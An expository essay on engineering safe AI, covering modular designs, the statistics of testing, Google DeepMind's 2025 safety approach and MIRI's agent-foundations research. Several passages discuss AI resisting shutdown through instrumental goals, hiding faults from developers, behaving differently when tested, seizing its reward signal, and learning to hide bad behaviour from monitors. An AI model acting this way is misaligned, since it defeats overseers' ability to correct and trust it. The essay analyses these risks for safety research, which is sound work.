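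Goertzel and Pitt describe how OpenCog's parts might work together to learn to recognise people's feelings. A perceptual component detects signs of someone's emotional state and activates related knowledge in the AtomSpace. That knowledge moves into the focus of attention. Other components then look for patterns in how the person's emotions change, and the system applies those patterns to people it has never met.

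Some of OpenCog's learning components were also useful on their own as narrow AI, so developers could test them outside the full system. But Goertzel wanted the components to work together closely, an idea he calls "cognitive synergy", which makes them less like Hora's subassemblies. A better reasoning component would put different conclusions into the AtomSpace, which could change what the attention system selects and what the other components learn. Replacing one part could therefore change how all of them behaved, even if developers didn't rewrite the others.

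A developer can read OpenCog's stated goals, which is one clear advantage over a trained network. But Goertzel and Pitt write that an explicit goal system does not guarantee that an AI will pursue the goals in it, because other processes in the system may lead it to act differently. OpenCog also allowed "spontaneous" activity that served no stated goal. In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt were testing simple goals for characters in virtual worlds, such as getting enough energy, reducing uncertainty and finding company.

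Goertzel and Pitt look for ways to improve the odds of safety rather than a proof of it, though they think it impossible to estimate by how much. One of their recommendations is to keep the early stages of self-improvement slow and to involve people heavily. An AGI that changes itself in isolation could go wrong before anyone noticed. They would therefore give it a strong built-in motive to consult people and other AIs about changes to itself, even though this would slow it down. They note that this is almost the opposite of "AI boxing", which limits an AI's contact with the world.

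They also want theory to advance alongside working systems, as Goertzel did in 2010. Revising both at each stage takes time, and Goertzel and Pitt proposed to gain that time by starting to build AGI sooner. Computers and programming tools keep improving, they argued, so the same ideas would produce an AGI more slowly in 2012 than in 2022, and slow progress would leave more room for theory. They believed that practical work was then in no danger of getting ahead of ethical theory. But starting early does not keep development slow later, and if early work attracts money and competitors, theory may even fall behind sooner.

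Goertzel and Pitt's advice conflicts with Drexler's on how similar AIs that check one another should be. Goertzel and Pitt would like a community of AGIs with similar ethics that correct any member that goes astray, and they expect this to work best if the members can easily inspect one another's minds. Drexler would make his critics as different as possible and give them little common knowledge. Similar systems might detect a fault in one another sooner, but they could also cooperate more easily against people, and they may all have the same fault. Goertzel and Pitt concede that their community would offer no protection if one member suddenly became far more intelligent than the others while its ethics changed.

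### Eighty tested modules

In Open Philanthropy's 2013 discussion, Amodei suggested that developers would have many pieces of an advanced AI long before the whole, and that "the pieces are safe. You can test them as much as you want." He offered this tentatively, as a claim somebody might make. He was answering Yudkowsky, who had said that the practical route to AGI was a goal-directed AI that helped to build itself. Amodei replied that ordinary automated tools might help almost as much.

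Developers can gather years of evidence about parts that are built early. Amodei's hypothetical vision module might fly planes and guide robots for a decade before anyone made it part of an AGI, and its users would discover many of its faults in that time. But the module could receive very different inputs inside an AGI, so evidence from planes and robots might not show how it would behave there.

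Earlier in the discussion, Amodei had asked Yudkowsky whether he was imagining 80 modules put together like Lego, and at what level the designers would have to start thinking about the system's overall goals. His number is useful for a calculation. Suppose that each module works 99.9% of the time, that failures are independent, and that the system works only if every module does. The chance that it works is

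0.999⁸⁰ ≈ 92%

If a system needs all 80 of its modules to work, and each fails once in 1,000 uses, the system fails about once in every 13 uses. If each module has a backup that fails independently, a module and its backup both fail only once in a million uses, and the system works 99.99% of the time. A backup with the same programming error as the original would not protect against that error.

The modules also have to work together. Eighty modules form

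80 × 79 / 2 = 3,160

possible pairs. If every pair interacted, and each interaction went well 99.9% of the time, all of them would go well only about 4% of the time. Engineers can avoid most of these interactions by following Hora. They might arrange the modules in eight groups of ten and let each group deal with the others only through a single shared interface. There are then 45 pairs inside each group and 28 pairs of groups, or 388 in all.

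| What has to work | How many | Chance that all work, at 99.9% each |
|---|---|---|
| Modules | 80 | 92% |
| Interactions, if every module can affect every other | 3,160 | 4% |
| Interactions, with eight groups of ten | 388 | 68% |

The figure of 99.9% is an assumption, and in a real system many failures would be harmless. The comparison still shows why the number of parts matters less than the number of ways they can affect one another. Developers can test each of the 80 modules early, as soon as it exists, but they can test interactions only when they have modules to put together. Faults that involve three modules at once are even harder to find, because 80 modules form 82,160 groups of three.

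### Accidents in which every part works

The calculation assumes that something fails. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that a system can be dangerous even when nothing in it has failed. In her account, safety is a property of the whole system, so engineers cannot establish it by showing that each component is reliable.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that its sensors produced a brief signal when the landing legs unfolded, well above the ground. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. Such signals were normal, and the software met its written requirements, which did not include ignoring the early signal. Replacing the sensor with an identical one, or testing the software again against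 the same requirements, would not have prevented the loss.

Safety measures can interact in the same way. In the Open Philanthropy discussion, Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI to design a facility to cure malaria. The design includes a small, uncontrolled AI, labelled something like "malaria curing efficiency modulator" in the documents. Amodei replied that people who examined the original AI's predictions ought to notice this component, because the predictions would be different without it. Yudkowsky said they would, unless somebody had prevented the AI from looking more than a year ahead, in the belief that an AI without long-term plans was safer. Limiting the AI's predictions and examining them are both sensible precautions, but the limit can hide the danger that the examination is meant to reveal.

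In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow explained that systems are especially prone to such accidents when they combine two properties. The first is complex interaction, which means that parts affect one another in ways operators did not expect and cannot easily see. The second is tight coupling, which means that one event follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a lecturer falls ill, students can take the course next term. A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought serious accidents in such systems were inevitable sooner or later. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device adds interactions of its own.

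Perrow also saw a conflict in how people should run such systems. To handle unexpected interactions, operators on the spot need freedom to investigate and improvise. An organisation cannot easily give them that freedom while also maintaining the central control and immediate, rehearsed responses that tight coupling requires.

A system made of separate modules can still be tightly coupled. A trading system might consist of 80 separate programs that react to one another within milliseconds, leaving no time to replace a faulty one. Drexler's design services would be much more loosely coupled, because people can take days to compare two designs for a factory. He expects people to hand control to AI where speed is decisive, as in missile defence and financial trading. He expects them to keep the large strategic decisions, because an AI able to make excellent decisions could instead present excellent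 options, and choosing among them need not take long. The safety of his model therefore depends partly on pauses between its steps, and a company in a hurry can remove those pauses while keeping all the modules.

### Tasks that are hard to divide

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in "Comments on CAIS" (2019) that many important tasks do not break down into separate services. For example, a chief executive deciding whether to close a factory has to weigh finance, law, staff morale, a rival's likely response and a promise made two years ago. Specialists can report on each of these, but someone still has to understand how they affect one another. If a single system with broad knowledge and a long memory does that better, companies will have a reason to use it.

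In his 2019 report, Drexler argues that specialised components often make a broad system better. A system that learns only from roads may rarely see a child run after a ball, while a component that learns about people from many settings will have learned that children do this. He also doubts that anyone would train one network from start to finish on tasks as different as conversation, driving and AI research, because it is hard to see which inputs and measures of success would suit them all. Language models have weakened this second argument, because developers now train a single network on text about nearly every subject and use it for many different tasks. Researchers have to measure whether such a network contains separate parts of its own. The open agency model already allows for general-purpose networks, since it separates the roles but doesn't specify what fills them.

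In the Open Philanthropy discussion, Amodei proposed that an AI should keep as little memory as possible between steps, so that it would have less opportunity to manipulate people over time. A navigation program already works almost like this. After a mile, it can calculate the rest of the route from the new position without remembering how the driver got there. Yudkowsky replied that building a 747 is harder to divide into separate steps than driving across town. If an AI designs a wing and then loses its memory, it will struggle to design the rest of the aircraft to fit, unless it arrives at much the same overall design again.

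He added that success would be no more reassuring. If the AI can reconstruct the rest of the plan from the wing, it can also reconstruct whatever led it to manipulate people the first time. Erasing its memory of the bad plan would not remove the plan's cause.

This is a good argument against relying on erased memory, but it does not show that only one mind can design an aircraft. Manufacturers regularly give the wings and the engines to different teams, who work to shared specifications for weight, size and load. But whoever writes those specifications must understand the whole aircraft to do it well. In Drexler's services, too, one component would have to divide up the work and make sure the results fit together.

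One objection is that a single module will contain the whole problem of control. A system might have a hundred simple modules and one planner that understands the world, foresees how people will react and decides what the others should do. All the difficulties of controlling an AGI would then apply to the planner, and the other modules would be little more than its tools.

Drexler replies that the open agency model never depended on dividing ability among its parts. The planner may be as capable as anyone likes, but it only writes proposals and does not choose among them or carry them out. Rival planners and critics may be equally capable. The planner's power to do harm comes from its role in the organisation as well as its intelligence, and its developers control that role. Drexler accepts that the individual models may be imperfectly aligned with what people want, but expects the structure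 to make their failures less catastrophic.

The answer is strongest when recognising a bad plan is easier than inventing a good one. Checking that a proposed bridge will carry its load, for example, takes much less skill than designing it. The answer is weakest when the planner understands something that none of the critics do, as with the mislabelled component in the malaria plan. Developers can replace a critic that misses such a component, but only after they discover the mistake.

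## How much can testing prove about a system?

Developers find most mistakes by testing, so how far they can rely on correction depends on what they can learn from tests. Suppose engineers test the delivery robot's brakes 1,000 times, and the robot stops within one metre every time. The engineers now know that the brakes rarely fail under those conditions, but they can't rule out a failure.

### A long run without failures

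Let *p* be the unknown chance that the brakes fail in any one trial. If the trials are independent and the conditions stay the same, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a long clean run unlikely. Engineers can work out how high the rate would have to be for the chance of such a run to drop to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

When *n* tests produce no failures, statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, *n* tests would all succeed less than one time in twenty. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −2.996.

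| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | under 2 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 17 hours |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 5.7 years |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 5,700 years |

In Open Philanthropy's 2013 discussion, Yudkowsky imagined drawing from a barrel whose contents never change. After 1,000 draws without a failure, he would trust the next one to have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of a failure after *n* draws without one is 1/(*n* + 2), or 1 in 1,002 here. His figure is therefore about right as a best guess. An upper bound should be more pessimistic, because the true rate could still plausibly be three times as high.

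Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could test the parts of a complex AI and then honestly calculate a 90% chance that the whole would work. If the calculation were sound, he said, slightly more effort should raise the figure to 99.99999%. Testing would take far more effort than that, because about 30 trials without a failure are enough to put a failure rate below 10%, but putting it below one in ten million takes about 30 million. Slightly more effort could make that much difference only if the confidence came from understanding why the system works.

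### Software that must almost never fail

A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that a system that meets this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft has many such systems.

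In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA worked out how long it would take to confirm such a figure by testing, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. If engineers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait about 114 years for one failure, and one failure is too little evidence for a good estimate.

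Fixing bugs as they are found does not shorten testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend line to data from an experiment in which researchers removed bugs from a program one at a time. The program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. On the trend line, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of what it had been. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 repairs, but failures would by then be so rare that finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

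At first, a handful of repairs made failures more than a thousand times rarer. Progress then slowed because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a command-and-control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

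A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. Strictly, engineers who change the software must start counting clean trials again from zero. Modules let engineers keep some of their earlier test results. If they replace only the robot's braking module, their tests of the planning module by itself still count, although their tests of the two together may not.

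Engineers might instead have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs and their errors are independent, two versions will be wrong together about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would produce. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail. Showing by testing that three versions almost never fail together would take about as long as testing one extremely reliable program.

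Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that if a system runs for *t* hours without a failure, an engineer with no earlier knowledge of it should conclude that it has an even chance of running for another *t* hours without one. An engineer who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure would therefore have to test for a billion hours. An engineer with only 1,000 hours for testing could not conclude that the system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, unless they already had strong reasons to believe it.

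This result supports the design-first camp's view that confidence has to come partly from understanding the system. But in 1993 Littlewood and Strigini did not think proof could make up for the limits of testing, because a proof can be mistaken or rest on a poor model of the real world. They also considered relying on a development method that had always worked before. If a method has succeeded in ten projects out of ten, the reasoning used for Yudkowsky's barrel gives a 1-in-12 chance that the next project will fail.

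Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still stood by their basic message, but said they had never claimed that one numerical limit applied to every system. Faster computers now let engineers simulate a very large number of trials cheaply, but engineers then have to ask whether the simulation is accurate and whether their method of judging the results (the "test oracle") is reliable.

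A laboratory that ran a million independent test conversations with an AI every day would reach three billion in about eight years, but it would also have to judge all of them correctly. A long plan from a system that understands more than its judges is harder to check than whether a robot stopped within one metre. In the Open Philanthropy discussion, Steinhardt suggested asking an AI what it expects the world to be like in 20 years. Yudkowsky imagined it replying that nanomachines will have consumed the Earth, with a 20-page explanation. Amodei said he would reject any plan with that result and change the AI's design. Yudkowsky then imagined the AI blaming people for the disaster and predicting that it would come a year sooner if they shut the AI off. Amodei said he would still shut it off unless he had very high confidence in the AI's honesty and values. His answer is sensible, but it means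 that the test's value depends on how much people already trust the system.

### When conditions change

The 3/*n* rule applies only while the conditions stay the same. Let *s* be the share of real cases that belong to some kind missing from the tests. The overall failure rate in use is then

(1 − *s*) × *p*(familiar) + *s* × *p*(new)

If a robot has stopped safely in all 10,000 trials on dry floors, its failure rate on dry floors is probably below 0.03%. But if 1% of the floors it operates on are wet, and nobody has tested it on a wet floor, its overall failure rate could be as high as about 1.03%. If all the floors are wet, it could be 100%. Another million trials on dry floors would barely change either figure.

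Bridge engineers can partly avoid this problem by testing beyond the expected load. A bridge that holds twice the expected load will very probably hold the normal one, because more weight puts more strain on the same structure. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually has no such scale of stress. It tends to fail on particular combinations of events, so a program may handle two inputs correctly and fail on one between them.

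More trials may not help at all. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that aims at smiles behaves exactly like one that aims at happiness until it can make smiling faces directly. Before then, the AI is equally likely to make each person happy under either goal, so by Bayes' rule, seeing it make 10,000 people happy leaves the odds between the two goals unchanged.

In a better test, the developers would give the AI a way to make the faces and watch whether it used it. They would have to think of that difference beforehand, or be able to inspect the goal inside the system. If the AI can tell tests from real use, that is another difference in conditions, and repeating the same test would not remove it.

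Steinhardt had argued that ordinary change would expose fragile systems long before they became dangerous. He gave the human brain as an example of a robust system, because no single part makes its decisions and losing one part doesn't stop the rest from working. Yudkowsky agreed that brains cope well with the kinds of change they evolved under, and with changes somewhat beyond those, but he cited high-fructose corn syrup as something they had not evolved to handle. Steinhardt replied that people "don't go that haywire."

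A system's survival of past changes in its conditions is evidence that it will survive the next one, but each change counts as only one trial, however many times the system runs in between. After 20 changes without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the chance of disaster at the next change is about 14%. Even this assumes that the next change resembles the earlier ones. When Steinhardt asked why the step to superintelligence should be fundamentally different, Yudkowsky said that the problems were similar at a deep enough level, which was why there was any hope. He still expected many things to change for the first time in that step.

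Muehlhauser compared the work to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers test some parts statistically, prove properties of others and add spare hardware. He and Yudkowsky both thought a superintelligence would be much harder. Steinhardt objected that a Mars rover benefits from a very restricted environment: "Space is really nice, because there's not that much stuff." He concluded that engineers should rely less on formal proof as the environment becomes more complicated. Amodei summed up the disagreement as whether to respond to that complexity by trying harder to prove things or by thinking in more statistical terms.

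### Karnofsky's laboratory

Karnofsky thought making AI safe was so difficult that people had practically no chance of succeeding without better tools, which he expected progress in AI to supply. To him, the "correct laboratory" was one where researchers could experiment on a working AI instead of relying on pure theory. He also doubted that anyone would have to set an AI's final goals and switch it on without first having many opportunities for testing that did not exist in 2013.

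Theory developed before a working system exists may also describe the wrong kind of system. Much of MIRI's reasoning concerned an agent that chooses actions to maximise a utility function, which Steinhardt called a bad framework for AI. Yudkowsky accepted that a logical problem MIRI was working on might never arise in a real AI. He valued the problem because it was precise enough for people to start working on.

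His reply to Karnofsky resembled MIRI's argument about Shannon and chess. Before adding human supervision or other practical compromises, he wanted to know what problem a safe AI has to solve. Steinhardt thought it was fair to ask for this detail, since "use humans to supervise the AI" doesn't specify how the AI would learn the right values from them.

Karnofsky was right that opportunities for testing would come. Developers now test working models at every stage of their work, and they can study how those models behave, which nobody could do in 2013. But his argument depends on early systems being similar enough to dangerous ones for the lessons to apply. By studying an early AI that cannot deceive them, testers can find out a lot about how it learns, but much less about what it would do if it could deceive them.

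### When trial and error is enough

Trial and error is adequate when the fault is visible, the harm is limited, the repair reaches every copy, and the next failure resembles the last. A spelling checker meets all four conditions. Its users see the wrong correction, lose a few seconds and report it. The company updates every copy, and the next complaint will probably be about a similar mistake with another word.

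Some faults stay hidden even when they happen every day. Before the discussion, Yudkowsky had made up an example of a bank whose lending software is forbidden to consider race but learns to reject Black applicants through something correlated with it. He said something very similar then happened. Each applicant sees only one rejection, which might have an ordinary explanation, so somebody has to compare thousands of decisions to find the fault.

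The more harm a failure could do, the fewer such failures developers can accept as a way to learn. If a wrong answer wastes five minutes of a user's time, a company can learn from thousands of wrong answers. Learning from failures that could shut down a hospital risks far more harm. Distribution also matters, because a developer can replace a model on its own servers but may be unable to replace copies that people have downloaded.

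A repair is most useful when it also prevents similar failures. Yudkowsky doubted that repairs to a very capable AI would do this, and compared making them to playing whack-a-mole. He was thinking of convergent instrumental goals, which are intermediate aims that help with almost any final goal, such as gaining resources or avoiding being shut off. An AI told to build the highest possible stack of red blocks will build a lower one if people shut it off, so it has a reason to stop them. Developers might block one way of preventing shutdown, but there could be a hundred others.

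On this view, a sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goal could violate all four conditions at once. It would have a reason to hide the fault, because its developers would correct it if they saw it. It might do unlimited harm, prevent the repair, and act in a way that people could not have predicted from earlier failures. People might therefore have no chance to correct the system after its first serious failure.

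A good record with earlier systems cannot rule this out. To show from the record alone that a new generation of AI has less than a 1% chance of such a failure, developers would need 300 comparable generations without one. They will never have that many, and the generations would not be comparable if each was much more capable than the last. With so little data, nobody can show that the chance is high either. Both camps have to base their arguments on how such systems work and how suddenly their abilities will grow.

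### Where Google DeepMind draws the line

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, divides the risks into four groups. In a *mistake*, the AI does not know that its action will cause harm. An AI running a power grid might overload a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. In *misuse*, a person deliberately uses the AI to cause harm, and in *misalignment*, the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. *Structural risks* come from the way many people, organisations and AI systems affect one another.

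Shah and colleagues think ordinary safety engineering, including testing, can greatly reduce the risk from mistakes, because no adversary is involved. They also recommend releasing systems in stages, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, and using "shields" that check whether an action is safe. But developers cannot wait until an AI has significantly harmed humanity before deciding how to prevent further harm. For misuse and misalignment that severe, they must prepare defences before they have clear evidence that an AI could cause the harm.

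An adversary also makes the 3/*n* rule far less useful. Suppose one request in a billion gets past a model's safeguards. A user who types requests at random will almost never find such a request, but an attacker who has found one can use it every time. Shah and colleagues therefore want a separate "red team" to attack the safeguards. Its members would have advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences or deliberately weakened ones, to make up for the greater effort real attackers might put in.

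Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model that has the right goals. They also treat it as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring its actions in case the training failed. The researchers warn that developers may want to avoid using the monitor's alarms to train the model, because it could learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of stopping it, which would improve the test results without fixing the fault.

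This approach is still closer to correction than to complete prior design. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that other methods could offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but they are not sure those methods would be ready in time, because they find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They rely on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general abilities will not jump suddenly when computing power and research effort increase gradually. If that is true, developers can learn from each system before they build the next, as Collier argued. If AI advanced in one step from chatbots to a system that could replace all human economic activity, Shah and colleagues think developers would very likely miss a major problem.

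Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, people may not have much time to respond. Shah and colleagues think AI might speed up its own development so much that it passes through many levels of ability in a short period, and they suggest giving AI more of the safety work so that people can keep up. They leave goal drift and the new risks of superintelligence for later research. Yudkowsky most expects testing to fail in those cases, so a developer could accept the whole approach for the next few generations of AI and still agree with him about what comes after.

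Shah and colleagues want developers to write a safety case before relying on a system. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe. For misuse, a developer might cite tests of the model's dangerous abilities to argue that it can't cause severe harm. If the model has those abilities, the developer must use red-team results to argue that the safeguards are strong enough. Red teams can measure how hard the safeguards are to get past, but Shah and colleagues say that more research is needed to turn that into an estimate of the overall risk.

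## How far have attempts to specify an AI in advance got?

A safety case for an advanced AI would be stronger if developers could derive the system's behaviour from its design instead of estimating it from tests. MIRI spent years looking for the mathematics this would require, starting from what it means for an agent to reason and decide well. Since 2024 a larger group of researchers has pursued the more modest goal of proving that an AI's actions are safe, even if the AI itself remains opaque.

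### MIRI's research agenda

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) use the phrase "highly reliable agent designs" for systems that would reliably pursue their objectives, good or bad, even in situations their programmers never imagined. Finding good objectives and designing agents that allow human correction were separate parts of MIRI's work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted agents to allow correction because they thought mistakes in early systems were inevitable.

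Soares and Fallenstein, too, compared the work to Shannon's theory of chess, and they used Edgar Allan Poe as an example of how people reasoned without it. In an 1836 essay about a supposed chess-playing machine, Poe concluded that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position. He lacked Shannon's idea of searching a tree of possible moves. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to find similar ideas for intelligence in general, and they divided the work into four topics.

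*Realistic world-models* concern how an agent can learn about a world that it is part of. *Decision theory* concerns which available action is best. *Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what follows from known facts. Someone may know the position of every lever and ramp inside a complicated machine and still be unable to work out which of two chutes a ball will come out of. *Vingean reflection*, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about an agent more intelligent than oneself. A system can't check a smarter successor by predicting all its actions, because to do that it would already have to be as smart as the successor.

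Choosing the best action becomes confusing when other agents reason in the same way. Suppose a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If both stay silent, each serves one year in prison, and if both betray each other, each serves two. If only one betrays, the betrayer goes free and the other serves three years. The standard method treats the partner's choice as fixed, so betrayal saves a year whatever the partner does. But exact copies must choose alike, so each serves one year or each serves two, and staying silent is better.

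A sounder method would need a rule for what else changes when an algorithm's output changes, and Soares and Fallenstein had no satisfactory one. For example, they could not say what should happen if the partner runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or behaves the same way only 98% of the time.

### AIXI, an ideal agent outside its world

In 2000, Marcus Hutter wrote down a complete definition of an ideal agent, called AIXI. At each step, AIXI outputs an action, then receives an observation and a number called the reward from its environment. It chooses its actions to collect as much reward as possible.

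AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. It discards those that contradict what it has seen so far and gives each remaining program *q* a weight of 2^(−length of *q* in bits), so shorter programs count for more. If it looks only one step ahead, the value of an action *a* is

*V*(*a*) = Σ 2^(−length of *q*) × (reward that *q* predicts after *a*)

where the sum covers every program that fits the past. AIXI takes the action with the highest value. The full definition looks many steps ahead and assumes that the agent will also choose well at each later step.

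Suppose only two programs fit what AIXI has observed so far. A 10-bit program predicts that pressing a button will bring a reward of 1, and a 13-bit program predicts a reward of −10. The shorter program gets 2³ = 8 times the weight of the longer one. If the longer program has a weight of 1, pressing the button is worth 8 × 1 − 1 × 10 = −2, so AIXI doesn't press it if doing nothing brings a reward of 0.

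Nobody can run AIXI, because it considers infinitely many programs and some run for ever without producing an answer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which ones will do so. Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, but the work doubles with every extra bit of length. A limit of 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, allows about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs. A computer that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to choose one action. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built a rough approximation that learned tic-tac-toe and a simplified Pac-Man, but only by using a much narrower set of models.

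AIXI also cannot model a world that contains itself, and more computing power would not solve this. Every world that AIXI can model is a computable program, and AIXI is not computable. The limited version has a similar problem, because no candidate program may run long enough to simulate an agent that runs all of them. The definition assumes that only actions and observations pass between the agent and the world, so it cannot describe water leaking into the agent's computer and changing how it reasons.

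AIXI's goal is also a poor one to build from, because the reward is one of its inputs, and a capable agent of this kind could do best by seizing control of that input. Soares and Fallenstein would prefer to score an agent by what happens in the world, such as how much diamond it makes. But then the agent has to identify diamonds in its own model of the world. If its designers define diamond as an arrangement of carbon atoms, and the agent starts modeling the world with quantum physics, they need a rule for locating the atoms in the new model.

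Before anyone could build an AI from AIXI, they would need an approximation that runs and whose errors they understand, a way for the agent to model itself as part of the world, and a goal about the world instead of the agent's own inputs.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Suppose an AI is considering whether to replace itself with a faster successor. Both reason in the same formal system *T*, a fixed set of axioms and rules for proving statements. The successor will act only when it finds a proof in *T* that the action is safe, and the parent can confirm this by reading the successor's code. To conclude that the successor's actions really will be safe, the parent needs one more step:

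if *T* proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.

People who trust mathematics take this step without thinking. But the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that for any statement *P*,

if *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*", then *T* proves *P*.

*T* can therefore prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true" only when it can also prove *P*. If *T* could prove this for every statement, including "0 = 1", it would prove that 0 = 1.

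This follows from the fact that no consistent system containing ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem). Suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*", and add the axiom "*P* is false" to *T*. The enlarged system can deduce that *T* does not prove *P*. This means that "*P* is false" does not contradict *T*, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency and must be inconsistent. Since adding "*P* is false" to *T* produces a contradiction, *T* proves *P*.

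The parent can approve its successor's actions only if it has itself proved in advance that each one is safe, so it has little use for a successor.

An AI can approve a successor that reasons with a weaker system than its own. If the parent uses *T* plus axioms stating that whatever *T* proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses *T* alone. But that successor must then choose a still weaker system for the next generation. An AI that starts 100 levels up can make 100 such replacements. Yudkowsky's billion self-modifications would require a billion levels, and although each modification was meant to improve the AI, each would weaken its reasoning.

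Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. Soares and Fallenstein reported partial solutions in simplified models and found that much of the difficulty carries over to early systems of logic that use probabilities.

Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. Bárász and colleagues (2014) studied programs that read each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two programs stays silent if it can prove that the other will, and otherwise betrays. Let *P* be "both stay silent". If there is a proof of *P*, each program will find it and stay silent, so *P* will be true. The programs can prove that conditional statement, so by Löb's theorem they can prove *P*. Both therefore stay silent, and a program that always betrays can't exploit either of them.

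Language models act without proofs, so the Löbian obstacle does not stop them from helping to build their successors, but they also have no proof of safety to pass on. The theory still lacks a way for an agent that is uncertain about most things to justify trusting a smarter successor without making that successor a weaker reasoner.

### Probabilities for unproved statements

Some decimal digits of π are so far along that nobody has calculated them. The claim that a particular one of these digits is a 7 is already either true or false, and a computer with enough time could settle it. Until then, 10% seems a sensible probability. Ordinary probability theory would require a probability of 0 or 1, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes.

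In 2014 MIRI had no good replacement. Hutter and colleagues had defined an attractive way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, but Sawin and Demski proved that no program could even approximate it. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published logical induction, a method that a program can carry out.

Garrabrant and colleagues imagined a market in which each statement has a contract that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. The contract's price is the probability assigned to the statement. The traders are programs with fixed strategies that run in a reasonable time. The researchers required that no such trader be able to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

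This rules out persistent mistakes. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a particular distant digit of π is a 7, and the market keeps pricing such contracts at 20 cents for one digit after another. A trader that sells 1,000 of them collects $200. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, it pays out only about $100, and it can repeat this for ever. The price must therefore move towards 10 cents, unless there is a quicker way to predict the digits.

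The algorithm considers more traders each day, limits how much each can lose, and searches for prices at which they cannot gain as a group. In the long run its probabilities become consistent, so the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1. It learns patterns long before it can prove the individual cases. It also learns to give a high probability to the claim that its own axioms will not produce a contradiction within a given number of steps. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because a high probability is not a proof.

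Logical induction was probably the agenda's greatest success, but nobody could build an AI with it. The algorithm finds its prices by brute force, which takes far too much computation. Its guarantees also apply only in the long run, and there is no useful limit on how long it may be badly wrong first. The theory allows a trader to win a large but finite sum, so it permits any finite number of serious mistakes, but an AI that is deciding whether a plan would kill people needs to be right about that plan. Logical induction also supplies probabilities but no method for choosing an action.

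### Would the theory help with real systems?

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, assessed MIRI's agenda in 2017. He agreed that AIXI and standard decision theories were unsatisfactory, and that people should worry about any advanced AI whose behaviour they could not explain. But he gave only about a 20% chance that the theory, once mature, would significantly help researchers build a safe advanced AI, even if they did little other work on the problem. Taking other research into account, he lowered the figure to about 10%.

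One reason was that Dewey could find no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. He also thought more AI researchers would support the work if it were very promising. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers, and the reviewers generally thought the papers had little potential to reduce the risk. Dewey considered whether MIRI's unusual writing style explained this, but thought the reviewers had understood the papers.

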